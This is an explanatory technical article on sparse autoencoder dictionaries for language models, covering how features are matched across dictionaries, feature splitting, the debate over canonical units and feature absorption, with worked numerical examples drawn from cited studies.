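# General and context-specific features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

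## What a feature dictionary is and what makes a feature shared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a long list of features, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes, transit infrastructure or the Golden Gate Bridge. This has made SAEs a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

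Features differ in how general they are. One may fire across thousands of unrelated documents and reappear whenever somebody trains another dictionary, while another may fit one narrow kind of input and exist in a single dictionary. Anyone relying on features needs to know which kind gives explanations that still hold on new text, and which kind can be used to change the model's behaviour in the intended way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards nearer-term safety work, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools that read activations directly more urgent.

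### Why single neurons are hard to read

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). This vector, called an activation here, is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Interpreting each position in the list, or neuron, separately works only occasionally, because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A high value then doesn't show which of those things was present.

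Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for the single coordinate that best represented an apostrophe, but it carried different information at different strengths. A feature from their SAE represented apostrophes much better, firing mostly on them and more weakly on other punctuation. When they removed this feature from the activation, the model's prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English, fell the most.

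The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets one of these directions, and only a few concepts are present at any moment, the overlaps cause little interference. Each neuron then contributes slightly to many concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this is still a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough neurons for every concept. They also give another reason not to expect readable neurons in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. No operation there treats the individual axes specially,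 so nothing pushes a concept to line up with one of them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compute it like this:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature activation: how strongly feature $i$ fires on this input. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ as

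$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and $d_i$, scaled to length 1, is the feature direction. $F$ is the number of features, or the width of the dictionary, and is normally much larger than the number of neurons.

Take a model with only three neurons. Feature A, for legal text, has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and feature B, for percent signs, has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose the activation is (3, 11, 8), and the encoder returns 5 for A, 10 for B and 0 for every other feature. With no offset, the decoder gives

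$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 10\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (3,\,4,\,0) + (0,\,6,\,8) = (3,\,10,\,8)$$

which is off by 1 on the second neuron and exact on the other two. The second neuron is also the polysemantic one. Of its 10 rebuilt units, 4 come from the legal text and 6 from the percent sign, and nobody could tell that from the neuron alone.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

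$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error, which is 1 in the example. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total activation, 15 in the example, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without some penalty of this sort, the SAE could activate thousands of features for every input, and there would be little reason to expect any one of them to be meaningful.

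Because the L1 penalty grows with the strength of each active feature, it makes the encoder underestimate that strength. Suppose an activation consists of exactly 10 units of B. If the encoder returns $c$ units, the loss is $(10-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = 10 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 10. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and set the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the sparsity directly. Barez and colleagues describe several variants in between, such as JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.

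Either way, training favors sparser reconstructions. A third feature pointing along (3, 10, 8), for percent signs in legal text, could reconstruct the example's vector on its own. TopK would use one slot instead of two, and the L1 total would fall from 15 to about 13.2. If the combination is common and the dictionary has room, such a narrow feature is worth including.

The standard score for the rebuilding is explained variance,

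$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs of width 16,384 on one layer of the small language model GPT-2. These scored 0.862 with 32 features active at a time, 0.892 with 64 and 0.902 with 80. An L1 SAE with about 62 active features managed 0.833, and shrinkage is a likely part of the reason.

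Larger models need larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to about a third unexplained. The largest dictionary's size overstates how many features were in use, since 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

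### Four things "shared" can mean

When people call a feature general or shared, they may have any of four properties in mind.

The breadth of a single feature in a single dictionary is the range of contexts in which it fires. The simplest measure is firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, but a feature for commas would score high without being broad in any interesting sense. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore add token entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's firings that fall on token $v$. A feature that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens scores about 2.1. Token entropy is still an incomplete measure. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found has a very narrow subject, but it fires on pictures of the bridge as well as on text, although the SAE was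 trained only on text. By contrast, the apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found is narrower than the concept "apostrophe", because two other features cover contractions like "I'll" and "don't".

Persistence compares dictionaries of different widths, all trained on the same data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector), using nine widths that double from 512 to 131,072. They count a feature as persistent if every wider dictionary contains a match for it. A feature at width 4,096 therefore needs a match in all five wider dictionaries.

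Seed stability measures how often a feature reappears across SAEs that have the same width and training data and differ only in the random numbers from which training starts. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 such SAEs, took one as the anchor and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a match. A feature with matches in 76 of them has an estimated stability of 76/95, or 0.8. They call a feature stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below.

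Universality concerns what different models have in common. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models arrive at the same computations but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge the weak form to be better supported.

The evidence suggests that neither a feature's breadth nor how often it fires determines whether it recurs across training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of a small model, Pythia-160M. Both runs produced two narrow features, one for percent signs and one for adverbs of frequency such as "often". The first run also produced a much broader feature, for definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, which had no match in the second. This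 feature was not just noise, since its written description scored 0.91 out of 1 in a test of how well descriptions separate text where a feature fires from text where it does not. Paulo and Belrose also found a fair number of unmatched features that fire more often than features present in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues report that their stable features range from single words to broad concepts with many possible wordings.

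A feature could also be stable across seeds but not persist in wider dictionaries. In a dictionary of width 4,096, Peng and colleagues found a feature that fires both on mathematical transformations and on the Transformers franchise, while their widest dictionary has separate features for the two. A blended feature like this could appear with every random seed at the narrow width and still have no match in a wide dictionary. Neither test measures universality, since both keep the model fixed. A percent-sign feature could have a counterpart in every language model and still be narrow, but finding those counterparts would require comparing models.

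Researchers disagree about what a missing match means. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" among many, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On that view, a description of an unmatched feature is partly a description of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues think atomic features exist and that a dictionary of limited width learns the most common ones first. An unmatched feature is then more likely to be a blend of atomic features that a wide enough dictionary would separate.

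### How to match features between dictionaries

Three of the four properties depend on deciding when two features are the same. Features can't be matched by number, because feature 12 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling all the features of an SAE gives a network that computes exactly the same function, with weights that look quite different.

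Most researchers compare features by their directions. The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers commonly count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a similarity of 0.7 would almost never occur by chance. A better argument for using a cut-off is that the similarities in Paulo and Belrose's data form two groups, one high and one low. The exact value is still a convention. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell for every type of SAE, although the ranking of the types stayed the same.

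The number of shared features also depends on whether two features can match the same one. The nearest-neighbour rule allows this, since it matches each feature in the first dictionary to the most similar feature in the second. Suppose features P and Q have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature R in the other dictionary, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with S, the only alternative. The nearest-neighbour rule counts both P and Q as matched. A one-to-one rule pairs P with R and Q with S, but Q and S are too dissimilar to count as a match. The Hungarian algorithm is the standard way to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

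The choice of matching rule hardly matters for dictionaries of equal width. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of matched features under the two rules and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose also saw almost no difference, though their own definition is stricter in another way. It requires a feature to have the same partner whether one compares decoder directions or encoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. The rule can matter more between dictionaries of unequal width, since several narrow features may be similar to the same broad one (feature splitting). Peng and colleagues use a one-to-one matching with as many pairs above the threshold as possible, and check it against a stricter version that keeps a pair only if neither member had another candidate.

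Starting SAEs from the same random seed can inflate any of these counts. One earlier study matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that the study's good matches depended on this.

The other approach compares the features' activations rather than their directions. One runs both SAEs on the same texts and computes the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in proportion. Peng and colleagues also set this threshold at 0.7. Either measure can find a match that the other misses. For example, a general feature may keep its direction in a wider dictionary but stop firing on cases that a narrower feature now covers (feature absorption).

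The reverse case follows from an identity that Peng and colleagues use. Let a parent concept have direction $a$ and activation $z$, and let its child, which is present only when the parent is, have direction $c$ and activation $w$. Then for any $\lambda \geq 0$ (a free number here, not the penalty rate)

$$z\,a + w\,c = (z + \lambda w)\,a + w\,(c - \lambda a)$$

The right-hand side rebuilds the same vector, and both features fire on exactly the same inputs as before, but the child's direction has tilted away from the parent's. If $a$ and $c$ are at right angles and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the old and new child directions have a cosine of about 0.55. The old and new child features therefore match perfectly by activation but not by direction.

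The share of features that persist also depends on the measure. At width 4,096, 72.6% of features persist by direction on the model gemini-embedding-2, but 59.7% persist by activation. The figures are closer on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, at 69.4% and 66.4%. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that directions can look fairly stable across repeated training runs while activations often do not.

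There is less choice of measure for universality. The first of those two models produces vectors of 3,072 numbers and the second vectors of 4,096, so the cosine between directions in the two models is undefined. Having the same number of dimensions would help little, because the axes of one model have no fixed relation to the axes of the other. Correlating activations avoids the difficulty, since it only requires running both models on the same texts.

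## How one broad feature splits into several narrow ones

When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several narrow features often replace one broad one, which is called feature splitting. The narrow features point in similar directions to the broad one and together fire on roughly the same inputs. A wider dictionary usually also has features for concepts that had none in the narrower one, which is discovery rather than splitting. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes splitting from absorption, where a concept's own feature fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present.

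### From one base64 feature to many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named this "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. At width 512, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. At width 4,096 there were three base64 features, and at 16,384 there were many more.

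Two of the three base64 features were easy to tell apart because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave much less weight to another digit. This is probably a side effect of tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token suggests that the next character isn't a digit. The third feature had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on. Its strongest examples encoded readable text, while those of the other two features did not. The model was distinguishing kinds of base64 that nobody had thought to look for, and this distinction wasn't visible in the narrowest dictionary.

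When a feature splits, the narrower features can also predict different words. At width 512, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. At 16,384, a feature for "the" in machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while one for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". The splits didn't form a strict tree, because some features merged with others from one width to the next.

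Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealized set of features. Similar features in that set would form tight clusters, and a narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with one vaguer feature. If so, the exact width wouldn't matter much, because a narrow dictionary would be a fair summary of a wide one.

Templeton and colleagues saw both splitting and discovery in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of about 1 million features had one for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features that looks like discovery, because even the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed unrelated. The 34-million dictionary was still far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about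 60% of them.

### Why a common concept splits before a rare one gets a feature

Training minimizes average loss, so a feature's value depends on how often it helps as well as how much it helps each time. A dictionary can therefore have eleven features for San Francisco and none for many London boroughs.

Suppose a dictionary has room for two more features. One concept occurs on 1% of tokens and has three equally common subtypes, which so far share a single feature. Measure error so that leaving a concept out entirely costs 1 on each token where it occurs, and suppose the shared feature leaves an error of 0.5 on each subtype. The concept then contributes $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$ to the average error. Two more features would give every subtype its own and remove all of this, so they gain

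$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{2} = 0.0025 \text{ each.}$$

Suppose a new concept occurs on 0.1% of tokens and has no feature yet. A feature for it gains $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$, which is less than the gain from using both features to split the common concept. A new concept would have to occur on more than 0.25% of tokens to gain more than the split. The sparsity penalty also favors splitting, because the split still leaves one active feature on each of the common concept's tokens, whereas a feature for the new concept adds an active feature wherever that concept occurs.

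A small change in reconstruction error can determine whether narrow features count as splits of a broad feature or as new discoveries. If a direction has cosine similarity $c$ to a vector of length 1, the best reconstruction along that direction leaves a squared error of $1 - c^2$. In the same example, the error of 0.5 means that the broad feature has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with each subtype. This is just above the usual cut-off of 0.7, so all three narrow features would count as versions of the broad one. If the error were 0.6, the similarity would be about 0.63, and the same split would look like three discoveries.

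Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the general form of this budget. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it when it has $n_i$ features, then training an SAE of width $N$ amounts to choosing the $n_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

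Splitting a concept into several features helps when $L_i$ keeps falling after the first feature. If one feature were always enough, wider dictionaries would simply add concepts in order of frequency. The formula assumes that every feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy directions at right angles, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. They also leave open how much of a real dictionary is used for common concepts rather than rare ones, since nobody knows the true frequencies or loss curves. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) instead derives splitting from conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet.

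There is good evidence that a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which of them had features. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of features that ever fire. About 12 million features fire in the largest dictionary, so its threshold is a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

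### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a wider dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304, and also used two public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

SAE stitching, a method from Leask and colleagues, takes a feature from the wider SAE and adds its term to the narrower SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel feature. If the reconstruction gets worse, the narrower SAE already represented that information. For example, if an activation contains 10 units of some direction and the narrower SAE already rebuilds 9 of them, adding a feature that supplies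 another 10 raises the squared error from 1 to 81. These are reconstruction features, and they have to replace their counterparts in the narrower SAE rather than be added alongside them.

Trying every combination of features would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues classify them by cosine similarity. A feature from the wider SAE counts as novel if its similarity to every feature in the narrower one is below a cut-off. For GPT-2 they chose 0.7, because features below that level tended to reduce the error, while those above tended to increase it. For Gemma the change came at about 0.4, so neither cut-off applies to all models.

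By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, or 43%, are novel relative to the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One novel feature fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.589 higher on inputs where this feature is active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 0.293 higher. As a baseline, 94% of features were reconstruction features in a comparison between SAEs of the same width, so only about 6% would count as novel.

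Leask and colleagues handle the reconstruction features by linking every pair above the cut-off and swapping each connected group as a whole. They added the novel features first and then made the swaps, which let them move gradually from width 768 to 12,288 through four doublings. The error fell on average in both steps. Most individual swaps raised it, but almost all of them reduced the number of active features. Many narrow features therefore seem to help by increasing sparsity, which the budget example mostly left out.

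In some of the swapped groups, a feature in the wider SAE closely resembles two or more features in the narrower one, which suggests that it combines them rather than dividing a single broad feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. Six features, one for each color and each shape, could represent every combination, but nine features, one for each combination, need only one active feature per input instead of two. A feature for percent signs in legal text would give the same saving. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and equally strong, the "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it closely resembles both. Someone who started from "blue" would see it split into a blue square, a blue circle and a blue triangle, and someone who started from "square" would see it split by color. This could be why Bricken and colleagues found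 merging alongside splitting.

### Breaking features into components

If wide dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues do this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 features (meta-features) on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, allowing an average of four meta-features to be active for each direction. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

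Many of the decompositions make sense. The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test this beyond a few chosen examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-features active on a feature and asked it to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time on a random sample of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

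The meta-features also resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from a smaller SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So one can describe features in the wide dictionary, at least roughly, as combinations of features in a narrow one.

### The argument against canonical units

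Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its features don't break down into smaller ones. They argue that no single dictionary width yields a canonical set. Narrow dictionaries are incomplete, because wider ones keep adding novel features. Widening a dictionary fixes this but makes it less atomic, because many features in wide dictionaries are combinations.

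The premise that dictionaries are incomplete is well supported at the widths researchers have tried. Stitching tests it directly by measuring reconstruction error. The London boroughs suggest that even 34 million features leave gaps, but they are weaker evidence because a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The count of 657 novel features is also weaker evidence than the drop in error. A feature that combines three equally strong concepts at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the cut-off would label it novel even if the narrower SAE already had all three. Testing a finite series of widths also can't rule out Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a much larger dictionary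 would be complete.

The premise about atomicity is more open to dispute. Unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would hardly compress into four components each, so the 55% of variance explained reflects real shared structure. But the other 45% may well include whatever is specific to Einstein beyond being a famous German scientist. Shared structure also doesn't show which description is more basic. Directions for Einstein and Edison could overlap because the model builds both from a "scientist" component, or because it places two separate people near each other. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) shares the worry about blended features but concedes that "Einstein" may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

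How far features decompose also depends on the SAE's training method. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares ordinary SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several widths at once. At the largest width, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary SAEs' directions, compared with 42% for the Matryoshka SAEs. Levinson targeted decomposition directly by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizing the main SAE for every direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between features' firing by 7.5%. It also raised the average score of the features' written descriptions from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1.

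These gains are modest, and only 51.6% of the individual features scored higher than their counterparts. In Levinson's showcase examples, the narrower features may be closer to atomic, but most were harder to describe accurately than the broad features they replaced. Ordinary training gave one feature for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The penalty separated "too hot" from "me too", and the two new features scored 0.681 and 0.174. Splitting "let" into three uses gave one feature that scored about the same as the original and two that scored lower.

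When SAEs of equal width were compared, 94% of the features had a close counterpart, which is more agreement than the paper's title suggests. The research group EleutherAI notes that this may depend on the type of SAE, and that earlier work found SAEs with an L1 penalty to be quite stable across seeds. In the argument against canonical units, the lack of uniqueness comes mainly from width, because SAEs of different widths produce different lists of features and nothing in the training procedure identifies one list as correct.

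The argument is strong against the claim that standard training would find canonical features if the dictionary were large enough. It is weaker against the claim that canonical features exist at all, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether they do. Peng and colleagues take the features that persist every time the dictionary is enlarged as evidence that canonical features exist.

### Choosing a width for the task

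Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary widths and keeping whichever suits the task, rather than looking for a single correct dictionary. They ran two kinds of test on their GPT-2 dictionaries. In the first, a simple classifier used a single feature to detect a property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of an Amazon review. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with width across eight datasets.

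The second test measured how cleanly a concept could be removed. The researchers ablated up to 50 features related to one class of text and checked whether a classifier for that class lost accuracy while classifiers for other classes kept theirs. On this test, scores tended to fall as dictionaries got wider, although not at every step. Splitting is a plausible reason, since 50 features may cover most of a concept in a narrow dictionary but only part of it in a wide one.

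Leask and colleagues admit that this advice doesn't help with choosing a starting width, and they tested only two fairly small models. The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found helps with rare concepts. Finding a feature specific to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens probably requires a dictionary with around a billion features that fire. For a common concept, a much narrower dictionary may be more convenient. The smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven to sort through.

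## How a general feature stops firing on particular cases

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, coined the term "feature absorption" for a general feature's failure to fire on cases that a narrower feature covers. Their main example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One feature there, number 6510, fires on words that start with S reliably enough to look like a detector for them, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires on variants of that word, and its direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction.

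On "short", feature 1085 adds about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 usually does. Its cosine similarity with the S direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does.

To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and set the SAE's features to zero one at a time. Zeroing feature 1085 lowered the score of the correct answer far more than zeroing any other feature. When they first removed the S component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So in this dictionary, a feature that anyone would label "short" carries the information that the word starts with S.

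### Why absorption lowers the training loss

In a simple example, a parent concept occurs on 10% of tokens and a child concept occurs on 1%, always together with the parent. Their directions $a$ and $c$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and each concept has strength 1 whenever it is present. The activation is then $a$ on 9% of tokens, $a + c$ on 1% and zero on the rest.

With a separate feature for each concept, the parent feature fires at strength 1 on 10% of tokens and the child feature on 1%. The mean total activation, which the L1 penalty multiplies, is

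$$0.10 + 0.01 = 0.110.$$

With absorption, the child feature has the direction $(a + c)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two concepts. By firing at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, it rebuilds $a + c$ without any help. The parent feature only has to fire on the other 9% of tokens, so the mean total activation is

$$0.09 + 0.01 \times 1.414 = 0.104.$$

Both solutions reconstruct perfectly, so their loss differs only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, because tokens with the child feature take up one slot instead of two.

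A simple encoder can produce this pattern. Give the parent feature the encoder weights $a - c$ and the child feature the weights $\sqrt{2}\,c$, with no offsets:

| Activation $x$ | Share of tokens | Parent feature | Child feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9% | 1 | 0 | $a$ |
| $a + c$ | 1% | $1 - 1 = 0$ | 1.414 | $a + c$ |
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap comes entirely from the $-c$ in the parent feature's encoder weights. The feature's decoder direction is still exactly $a$, so someone who compared only decoder directions would conclude that the dictionary had found the parent concept perfectly.

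Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The parent's encoder weights are $a - \delta c$ and the child's decoder direction is $c + \delta a$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the total activation on a token with both concepts is $2 - \delta$, so the loss is lowest at full absorption. Their proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, which would bring the cost in the example down to 0.100. Scaling the direction back to length 1 changes the total to

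$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.414. The conclusion therefore holds for the usual kind of SAE too, although the argument only compares solutions of this one form.

The saving is about 0.586 for each token where the child occurs, so common children create the strongest pressure. A child must also have its own feature before that feature can absorb anything.

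### Measuring absorption with first letters

A word's first letter makes a good test because anyone can check the answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples) on the model's activations at that last word. They used the probes as ground truth for what the activations contained.

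For each letter, the researchers then picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. No SAE performed as well as the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, these features had high precision but low recall: they rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones. In the least sparse SAEs, they had high recall but low precision.

Low recall could have several causes, so the researchers designed a metric specifically for absorption. They first find all the main features for a letter, because the letter may be split harmlessly among several features. For example, one SAE had separate features for uppercase and lowercase L that together covered the letter well. A further feature counts as a main feature if adding it to a small classifier raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

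The next step is to collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main feature fires. For each of these words, the researchers estimate how much removing each active feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters. They count the word as absorbed if one feature's effect is at least 1.0 larger than any other's and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. Then

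$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}},$$

where the denominator includes only words that do start with the letter. They chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, but the clear cases are far from the borderline. For "short", the effect of feature 1085 was above 6 and every other feature's was well below 0.5.

The researchers applied this metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. They also trained L1 SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. Every SAE they tested showed absorption. The rate rose with width and sparsity, varied widely between letters and had no obvious relationship with the model's layers. The training-loss argument predicts the effect of width, since a wider dictionary has room for more features like "short".

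These rates are probably too low. The metric misses cases where several features absorb the letter together, or where a main feature still fires, but weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so removing features at the original word has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the absorption metric to all layers, partial absorption and several absorbing features at once in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption worsened for every type as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Allowing more features to be active reduced absorption. The patterns were quite different on the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents spelling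 less well, so a test based on spelling would measure little.

Two later benchmarks depend less on letters and probes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. It measures how much each feature contributes to the activation's component along the probe direction. Full absorption requires the main features to be off and another feature to supply at least 40% of that component. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from 16,384 concepts, 10,880 of which belong to parent-child trees. Because the concepts are known, one can compute each feature's precision and recall directly, and the feature for an absorbed parent should have low recall.

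### When the parent feature still fires weakly

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four concepts whose directions were at right angles, then trained four-feature SAEs on them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution, including the negative encoder weight.

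In that experiment, each concept had the same strength every time it appeared. When the researchers varied the parent concept's strength, they found partial absorption. With the child concept present at strength 1, the parent feature fired at 0.22 when the parent concept's strength was 1.00, at 0.12 when it was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75.

This happens because the child feature can add the two concepts only in a fixed ratio. It fired at about 1.27, which equals $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$, so it added about 0.78 units of the parent concept for each unit of the child concept. The parent feature supplied the remainder, 0.22 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. In the third case the child feature added slightly too much of the parent concept, and a feature can't fire negatively to correct that. A researcher who counts any nonzero activation as firing would miss the first two cases, because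 the parent feature still fired weakly in them, while one who requires an activation of 0.5 would treat the parent feature as absent in all three.

Absorption can happen even when the child concept sometimes occurs without the parent. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both concepts, compared with 1.00 on inputs with the parent alone. Absorbing a small share $\delta$ of the parent reduces activation roughly in proportion to $\delta$. It also causes an error on the rare inputs where the child is alone, but this error grows only with $\delta^2$, so a little absorption nearly always lowers the training loss. In a similar toy model, a stronger sparsity penalty made the parent feature stop firing altogether when the child was present.

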